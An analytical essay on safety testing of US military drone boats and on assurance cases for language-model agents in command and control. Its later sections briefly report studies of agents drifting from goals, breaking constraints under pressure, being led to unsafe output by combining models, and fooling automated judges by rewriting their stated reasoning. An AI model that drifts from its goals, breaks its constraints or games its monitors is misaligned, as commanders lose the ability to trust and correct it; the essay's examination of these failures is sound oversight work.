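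A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the June accident began when an "inadvertent command" turned on the engine of a drone boat under tow. The journalist Katrina Manson describes the sequence of events in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing the drones out of a Californian harbour with their engines in neutral. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. The software then tried to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat it was tied to.

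The tow line was presumably shorter than 80 metres, so the drone could not comply with the rule however it moved. It pulled away, swerved from side to side and capsized the tow boat, whose captain had no way to take control of the drone. For reasons that remain unclear, it then sped back towards him until another captain put his own vessel between them. A third boat rescued him three minutes after the drone first moved, and he was not seriously injured.

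The 80-metre rule is a sensible safety measure in open water, but a harbour tow was outside its operating envelope. Only a lock kept the rule from acting during the tow, and one message could remove that lock. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

Reuters obtained videos of the July collision. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch on a stalled boat, another boat struck its side and vaulted over the deck. Reuters does not identify which company's boat had stalled. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July incidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, but it is plausible because each company can test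 its own product thoroughly and still miss a fault in how the products communicate.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its software.

### When stopping is unsafe

The May boats probably idled by design, though this account relies on Anduril's word. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025) summarises a reply by Palmer Luckey, one of the company's founders, who complained that the Journal had treated a boat's correct response to a faulty command as a failure. He was probably referring to the May trial. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes a longer reply, in which the company attributes the towing of "several" boats to a software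 fault. Both explanations can be true if one part of the software produced bad commands and another part correctly rejected them.

The boats' idling almost certainly had a shared cause. If each of 30 boats had an independent 1% chance of idling, the chance of more than a dozen idling in one trial would be less than one in a quadrillion. When a dozen boats idle in the same stretch of water, other vessels have to navigate around them. A designer who considers one boat at a time would see little harm in idling, because a motionless boat will not speed into anything.

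They may not have long to do it. BlackSea's boat can cover its advertised range at 22 knots, a speed at which a boat travels 80 metres in about seven seconds. The July collision shows the danger, but it is not evidence about a deliberate stop because that boat had stalled unexpectedly.

A better fail-safe state would depend on the surroundings. The boat could leave the traffic lane before it stops, but that means trusting its steering just after its software has rejected a command. Broadcasting its position and switching on lights would be less risky. A nearby crew could also have a simple way to take over the steering or cut the engine, which the captain in June lacked. Testers would then have to stop many boats at once, in traffic, and check that other boats could avoid them.

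### Useful failures or premature purchases

Anduril argues that failures are a normal part of testing. It says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year and that the reported setbacks are a "tiny fraction" of them. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, similarly argues that if the worst complaint about the company is that its products sometimes fail in tests, it is doing very well. A trial programme in which nothing went wrong would probably be too easy. These trials also exposed faults before the boats carried weapons, and the June investigation led to changes within the programme.

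But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea by August 2025, and the company was building dozens of boats a month. A fault found at that stage may be in every boat already delivered. The June trial was part of Replicator, a $1 billion programme that was meant to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August but delivered hundreds. Manson describes growing pressure as the deadline approached, but also some caution, because the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

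A trial with 30 boats is a good way to discover that many of them can idle at the same time, which a test of one boat might never reveal. The June accident is harder to defend than the idling. Engineers could have learned from a bench test that a single message unlocked the autonomy mode, and an ordinary hazard analysis should have covered how an 80-metre separation rule would affect a boat on a tow line. The Navy put crews beside the boats before anyone had done these simple checks well enough.

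Anduril also cites the view that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That is reasonable for a drone's range or hit rate, but not for safety, because a boat that was safe to tow only 85% of the time would endanger its tow crew on about one trip in seven.

The "tiny fraction" claim cannot be checked without a count of failures and their severity. The same problem arises with Anduril's Altius drones, two of which crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025. A spokesperson told Reuters that such incidents were isolated among hundreds of tests, but Anduril's published defence gives no total for failures. DroneXL (2025) reports that a $50 million Altius contract appeared on the day of the crashes. The contract covered testing, training and support, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon ignored the drones' failures.

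### Project Agincourt and readiness "on paper"

The Pentagon has since expanded its orders and plans. On 29 September 2026, the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium uncrewed vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes his plan to bring military operators together with entrepreneurs and move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units.

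In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They said competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops.

This corrects a weakness, because a programme can satisfy much of Directive 3000.09, or reach a high technology readiness level, largely by producing documents. Bringing in users early is also good advice. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) argues that more engagement with warfighters could make the Navy's operational tests timelier and more useful.

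The proposed replacement is vague, however. West and Strasiser want combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region, to be able to "wield" the systems in combat, but this standard sets no error limit or number of trials. "Urgency does not excuse imprecision," the two leaders say in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, yet MeriTalk reports that their letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

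According to the National Law Review, the office that leads Agincourt is responsible for development testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would therefore help decide whether the systems it has to deploy are ready. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would similarly give a new robotics command its own operational test authority. Armed services often test their own equipment, but they also need an independent check, and the Pentagon has cut the office that provides it.

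The schedule is much more specific than the readiness standard. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines for career plans, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander, who is due by 7 January 2027. None of the milestones that Vincent lists is a test result. The new command is due to open in October 2027, and no published criterion would require a delay if the systems are not ready by then.

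### Delay as an operational risk

The counter-drone memo of September 2026 extends the push for speed to safety approvals. It covers weapons that shoot down or disable drones, not the Navy's boats. It bans repeated safety reviews except where "a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

Repeating a review adds little when neither the weapon nor its use has changed, but recognising a change can be hard. In June 2025 a tow line turned a drone boat's safety rule into a hazard, though a programme office could have argued that the boat and its software were the same under tow as when the boat drove itself at sea. Retraining a classifier raises the same difficulty, and reviewers should assume that it creates a new risk until tests show otherwise.

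Under the memo, requesters also notify the defence secretary's office if an official has not acted on their request within 30 days. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a counter-drone task force. The announcement mentions no such requirement for approvals, so refusing takes more work than approving. Requiring written reasons for both would keep the pressure to decide without favouring approval.

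Whether delay is the greater risk depends on where the weapon will be used. Suppose that at a base under regular attack, a two-month delay would lead to 0.5 expected deaths, while further tests would prevent 0.1 expected deaths from mistaken shots. The base should get the weapon now. At an airfield inside the United States, attacks are rarer and more civilian aircraft are nearby, so the delay might lead to only 0.01 expected deaths and the tests might prevent 0.2. The memo's title refers to protecting American airspace, where the second example may often be more realistic. The memo also includes a statement that it does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members.

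### A port, a hulk and the missing failures

Three of Saronic's Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Barrett's *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). On 17 July, a Navy unit drove a BlackSea boat with an explosive warhead into the decommissioned assault ship *Peleliu* off Hawaii. The warhead worked and left a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

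Both attacks required boats, warheads and crews to work together, which no document could demonstrate, but they still cover very little. If all three boats in Iran reached their target, that shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 37%. A repair yard stays in one place, so a boat can reach it by coordinates without recognising anything. The *Peleliu* was an empty hulk that could not defend itself. Neither attack tested whether a boat could distinguish a warship from a fishing vessel.

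Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that the boat continues to pass testing milestones, but gives no failure rate for the year after the accidents. Good news has been easier to find. In April 2025, weeks before the first accident, the Navy's drone-boat office publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats. Naval Technology (2025) reports that BlackSea confirmed "successful participation" in a Baltic exercise held in June, the same month one of its boats capsized a tow boat in California. Both statements may be accurate, but the public learned of the failures mainly through journalists.

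In Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026), an industry representative makes a similar claim, that information from uncrewed boats cut commanders' decision-making "from hours to seconds". The article cites no measurement, and faster decisions are an improvement only if the information is correct.

In combat, crews often do not know what happened to a drone, which leaves another gap in the record. Suppose a unit launches 100 attack boats under jamming, confirms 40 hits and 20 misses, and loses contact with the other 40. Counting only the known outcomes gives a hit rate of 67%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 80%. The missing boats probably faced the worst jamming, so the lower end is more likely. Crews might also log a strike on the wrong vessel as a hit.

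Agincourt could make such reports less reliable by tying future spending to battlefield performance, because a unit that wants more of a popular boat would have a reason to submit its best videos and explain away its losses. Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony* reports that Hegseth wants realistic exercises and, where possible, combat to determine which technologies to develop fastest. To inform those decisions, units should record every launch, define success beforehand and count lost boats as failures until evidence shows otherwise. People outside the unit and the manufacturer should check the log.

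Competitions are easier to control, but a system can win by luck. If 20 systems each succeed half the time and get ten runs, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will succeed eight or more times. The organisers should test the winner again before they order thousands.

### What Ukraine's updates can show

The war in Ukraine is the best argument for learning during combat. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new capabilities can appear before the military has finished buying the previous generation. Waiting years for a complete test report would be pointless if the enemy had learned to jam the drone by then.

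Anduril says its engineers work alongside Ukrainian units, observing how systems behave, collecting data, installing updates and checking the results. According to the company, this work led to a major redesign of its Ghost reconnaissance drone, and the new version later met performance standards in US government electronic warfare tests. If so, engineers found the problem in combat and a controlled test then checked the fix, which is a sensible order.

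The published performance figures are poorly documented. Anduril says heavy jamming early in the war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Chomsky, who reported the company's reply, does not say who counted the hits, how many attacks the figure covers or whether it applies to Altius. DroneXL reports that the British Defence Ministry passed on the Ukrainian Navy's "satisfaction" with Altius, but satisfaction does not measure how often the drones hit their targets. Anduril also claims that an American brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with its Ghost X drone, but does not explain how effectiveness was measured.

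Ukraine's success at sea is good evidence that explosive drone boats work, but much weaker evidence for the autonomy software that failed off California. Reuters describes Ukraine's sea drones as mostly remote-controlled and priced at close to $250,000, whereas the US Navy wants swarms that can move without human command.

Better records could show whether software updates help. If an update raises a unit's hit rate from 10% to 15%, the unit needs nearly 700 recorded attacks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 attacks a day, that takes about five weeks per version. If engineers change the software every two weeks, the unit gets only 280 attacks with each version, enough to detect a rise to about 18% but not to 15%.

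Several units could pool their results, and Ukraine uses enough drones for this, having sent about a million to the front in 2024. But the enemy may change its jamming during the same two weeks, which makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable. Units could instead load the old software on half their drones, chosen at random, and fly both versions over the same period. Commanders may reluctantly accept this while they don't know which version is better, but not once one version is clearly losing more drones.

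This method works much better for hit rates than for rare mistakes. If 280 attacks produced no known strike on civilians, the true rate of such strikes could still be just over 1%, even if the unit knew what every drone had hit.

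## AI agents in command and control: can test results support an assurance case?

A hit rate measured on a test range or in Ukraine is of little use to a commander without an explanation of why it should hold in the next operation. An assurance case puts that explanation in writing so others can check it. The explanation is hardest to give for agents built on language models, a newer kind of military software that helps staffs plan and direct operations. Such an agent can pass a fair test and still behave differently in use, even if nobody has changed its software.

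### Claim, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why test observations support a claim about the system in service.

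A short case for the Plover might claim that, over farmland in dry daylight, a civilian vehicle passes the classifier on fewer than 1 search flight in 100. The evidence is that no civilian vehicle passed in 299 flights over a range. That is just enough for 95% confidence by the formula for flawless trials. The argument is that the range resembles the farmland, the army will use the same version of the classifier, and the flights were independent.

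Now suppose the range held 10 civilian vehicles and the farmland holds 300. The Plover flew over 2,990 civilian vehicles without an error, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.1% per vehicle. Over 300 vehicles, that rate would produce at least one error on about 26% of flights. The claim is clear and the evidence was counted correctly, but the argument holds only if the range had as much traffic as the farmland. A reviewer can catch this problem if that assumption is written down, but a readiness score would hide it.

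### Britain's rules: JSP 936

Britain's general policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), includes assurance. It covers far more than weapons. Its examples include software that develops courses of action or divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, so it would apply to a planning program that the Pentagon's directive on weapon systems arguably leaves out.

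The November 2024 version still appears to be in force. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but no later edition seems to be public. The policy has a second part, which gives guidance. AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, a page for project teams, lists a risk-assessment toolkit from that part as unavailable to the public.

The requirements apply throughout a system's life. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. They must show that the AI works across its operating envelope, including at the edges, and behaves safely outside it. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new.

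One clause deals directly with the argument in an assurance case. It requires a team that demonstrates performance on anything other than the final operational system to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. Doing this properly would have included counting the vehicles on the farmland.

Once the AI is in service, users must monitor its performance, and monitor its surroundings to make sure it is still inside its envelope. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The Ministry of Defence reserves the word "must" for compulsory requirements. But the policy requires monitoring only at an "appropriate" rate, and it gives no scale of dependability. One Plover unit might check its record every day and another every six months, and both could claim to comply.

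Risk owners must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. Critical risks need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers, while moderate and minor ones are approved within the organisation concerned, such as the Army. Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When an AI system moves from a developer to a user, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

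According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), these officers' first joint public account, they make sure that the right processes and escalation routes exist, while project leaders manage most risks locally. The officers do not test or certify anything themselves. This division of work is sensible because one officer cannot know every system in the Royal Navy. It also means the quality of an assurance case depends mainly on the project team and whoever reviews its work.

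The ministry's risk rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. A team could therefore give the Plover full credit for its abort key, even though jamming cut the chance of stopping a wrong dive to 13% in the earlier example. The weapon might then get a lower risk rating, and approval from a more junior official, because of a control that seldom works near the front. The rating would be safer if it counted a control only as far as tests had shown it to work.

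JSP 936 is also partly a statement of intent. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. The ministry's October 2025 report still described implementation as "at a formative stage". Neither document includes a completed assurance case for a weapon, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly project teams apply the policy.

### Agents that help run operations

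Command and control means directing forces, from setting a goal to planning, coordinating and adjusting what each unit does. An AI agent for this work combines a language model with a memory, tools such as databases and other programs, and a control loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues report that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

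A tester can mark each of the Plover classifier's labels right or wrong, but an agent produces a long sequence of searches, calculations, notes and messages. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. A task of 50 steps is then free of errors with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A real agent may correct its mistakes, which would raise the figure, or build on them, which could make the result worse than a count of errors suggests. Tests of single steps are therefore a poor guide to the finished plan. But checking only the finished plan can miss unsafe actions the agent took before reaching an acceptable answer.

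### 240 practices and eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods are adequate for such systems. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document described a distinct activity in enough detail to show what testers examine, at which stage of the life cycle, and against what criterion. The practices cover eight subjects, including performance, security, safety and teamwork between people and machines.

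The team then looked for the assumptions each method makes about the system under test. It kept an assumption only if a document stated it or it followed directly from the method's description. Eight remained, in four groups.

| Group | What the tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample them | It combines tools and steps in ways nobody listed |
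| | Testers know what inputs it will receive | It chooses its own sources during the task |
| | Its connections are fixed before use | It gains new tools, databases or partner agents |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Early differences and stored memories affect later steps |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes while the version number stays the same |
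| | Its goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| It can be judged from its parts | Parts behave together much as they did separately | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input |
| It can be supervised | An operator understands it and has the authority and time to step in | It changes, delegates work and acts quickly |

The 240 items in the review are descriptions of methods in public documents, not tests that anyone carried out. Armed forces may have better methods in classified programmes or in the unwritten habits of experienced testers. The team also interviewed about a dozen specialists, but chose them through personal contacts. The review is therefore good evidence that published guidance rests on these assumptions, but weaker evidence that military testers have no methods that avoid them.

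Five invented scenarios show what could go wrong. In one, an agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval group. In another, an agent plans a campaign with the help of specialised agents. The other three cover coordination between levels of command, cooperation between allies whose agents follow different national rules, and the allocation of units across a theatre.

### A planner that passes its tests

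The campaign planner shows most clearly how a good test result can mislead. A coordinating agent receives the commander's goal, splits the work among three other agents, one each for strikes, supplies and intelligence collection, and combines their answers into a plan. The numbers and details that follow are invented.

The testers give each of the three agents 200 problems that state the exact hour of the attack, and each agent solves 98% of them. If the agents' errors are independent, all three parts of a plan should be right about 0.98³ ≈ 94% of the time.

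Suppose a commander in the field wants to attack "early on day three", and the coordinator passes on that phrase. The strike agent plans the attack for 04:00, the intelligence agent sends drones over the objective at 06:00, and the supply agent schedules the fuel for 09:00. Each time is a reasonable reading of "early", but together they send tanks into an attack before their fuel arrives. If the agents interpret such phrases differently in one plan out of five, the share of workable plans falls from 94% to about 75% (0.94 × 0.8).

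The separate tests did not reveal this problem, because the testers had removed the ambiguity from every question. In a human staff, the supply officer would probably have asked the operations officer for the hour. Richard and colleagues point out that the coordinator replaces such conversations and so removes the checking that happened in them.

Testing the whole planner with vague orders would expose the fault, and the makers could fix it by requiring an exact time in every message. Suppose they do, the planner then produces workable plans 94% of the time, and the army fields it with an assurance case based on that result.

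Three weeks later, the planner has many notes in its memory. On day five it inferred from one blurred report that a certain bridge could not carry tanks. It stored this guess alongside confirmed observations and has not proposed crossing there since. An officer who reads one of its plans finds no mistake, because the plan is consistent even though it leaves out the best option.

Nobody has updated the software, so a rule that requires retesting after an update might not apply. The British duty to monitor performance does apply, but it helps only if somebody thinks to look for options the planner did not propose. Clearing the memory would restore the planner that the testers approved, but it would also delete three weeks of knowledge about the campaign, and building up such knowledge is one reason to have the planner.

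### What experiments have measured

A review of documents cannot show how often these assumptions fail. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. They did no experiments themselves, but they cite some relevant to three of the four groups.

Tests of a system's parts can badly underestimate the risk of the whole. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) attacked two supposedly safe language models one at a time, and each produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time. When an attacker used the two together, the rate was 43%. That rate comes from a deliberate attack, so it is not an estimate of how often an AI military planner would fail in ordinary use.

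Other studies concern whether an agent's behaviour stays stable. Dabas and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without stored memories and found that the memories could change an agent's behaviour, as the bridge note did. Arike and colleagues (2025) found that agents can gradually drift from their assigned goals. In a 2026 benchmark, many leading models broke constraints when the task put them under pressure to get a result. Newer models were not reliably safer, which weakens the hope that the next model will solve the problem, though the exact violation rates may already be out of date because agents have improved quickly.

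Variation between runs can also hide the effect a test is meant to measure. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents, and in seven of them the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. If a planner's success rate varies by five points each time the same test is repeated, a single run cannot show that a new design is three points better.

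There is less direct evidence about specification, though testers do have trouble recognising a bad sequence of steps. Reading every step takes people a long time, so developers often use another language model to judge the record. In the first benchmark marked by experts, no such judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that text could therefore influence the evaluation.

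These results come mostly from civilian tasks and laboratory benchmarks. Based on them, the assumptions can very likely fail in a command post too, but testers would have to measure a military planner's failure rate on the planner itself.

One way to check whether a system's memory has changed its performance is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it, with its original memory. Richard and colleagues suggest replaying a sample of real inputs through the frozen copy and comparing its results with those of the version in service. Suppose officers replay 200 planning problems. The frozen copy produces 180 workable plans (90%), and the version in service produces 168 (84%). On 20 problems only the frozen copy succeeds, and on 8 only the version in service does. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the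 time, so the officers should suspect that the memory has made the planner worse.

The comparison requires defining a workable plan, and officers may disagree on the definition. The frozen copy also lacks legitimate new information, such as the location of a new depot, and may do worse on some problems because of that. Still, this is one of the more practical proposals in the review, because it could reveal a change that version numbers don't reflect.

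### Narrower claims

A sceptic could reply that an army does not have to field such an open-ended planner, and could instead give the agent a narrow role, fix its version and have a person approve each result. Richard and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system behaves, but that narrower claims could still be supported if the methods for testing them mature, and they propose ten.

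| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from the stated conditions | Combat is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Reviews of each step | Slow for people, unreliable for automated judges |
| Rules check high-consequence actions before they happen | A program that blocks forbidden actions | Somebody must be able to write the rule exactly |
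| Testers can tell a real change from random variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide local instability |
| They can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and altered memories | Logs do not show which item caused it |
| Corrections reach everything based on the wrong information | Tests of deletion and rollback | Harm may come before every copy changes |
| Differences between the parts and the whole are known | Tests of the whole system in several arrangements | Too many arrangements to test |
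| Messages between agents are open to testing | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Planted faults | Plausible but wrong content can pass the checks |
| They can detect unexpected group behaviour | Monitoring of many signs of drift | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The first claim is much easier to support if the agent's job is small. Suppose an agent only checks whether a plan written by officers allows for enough fuel. It reads three named databases and has no other tools. Testers can list its inputs, calculate the right answer independently and sample the plans it is likely to receive. The makers can freeze the model version and clear the memory after each session, so that test results from March still apply in April. Most of the assumptions about specification and stability then hold reasonably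 well.

Written rules can also protect against some specific errors. In the scenario about allocating units, an agent proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put this in the same category as moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. A simple rule could block any move of a unit with a protective task until the commander approves it. Like the altitude floor on the X-62A, the rule works regardless of how the learned part reached its decision, but it would not stop the agent from moving the wrong maintenance unit.

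So the reply works for the fuel checker, but only because the army gave up most of what makes agents attractive. A system that scans every available source, retains information throughout a campaign and revises its plans without waiting for orders would violate the same assumptions. An assurance case for the fuel checker provides no useful evidence about that larger system, even if both use the same language model.

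Richard and colleagues would address the remaining uncertainty by requiring evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner. They would also require the whole system to be approved again if an agent is added or the connections between agents change. JSP 936 already provides for owners, monitoring and withdrawal from use, but it sets no general expiry date for test evidence. One would be useful for any system with a memory.

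### Whether human approval works

Human approval is the part of the reply with the least evidence. Richard and colleagues identified supervision as one of their four groups but did not assess it, so none of the ten claims covers whether an officer can control the system. They explain that supervision depends on the person as well as the machine, and the documents they reviewed did not cover methods for studying people. They add that supervision also depends on stability, because judging whether an officer trusts a system too much requires knowing how well it currently performs.

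Both reasons are fair, but the omission is large because armed forces usually cite human approval when other safeguards look weak. An officer would probably notice fuel that arrives five hours after the attack. The missing bridge is much harder to notice, because approving a plan does not involve searching for plans the agent left out.

The officer's workload also matters. The agent that allocates units produces proposals at its own pace, and most quickly when the fighting is heaviest. One officer has a minute for each proposal at 60 an hour but only 15 seconds at 240 an hour, which is less than it might take to find the unit on a map. An approval rate of 99% could then mean that the proposals are excellent or that the officer has stopped reading them, and automation bias makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

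Richard and colleagues recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why. Testers could go further and plant a few bad proposals during an exercise. If officers approve 99% of the sound proposals and 95% of the planted ones, their approval adds very little safety. Testers should also remove a good option from some plans and ask the officers what is missing.
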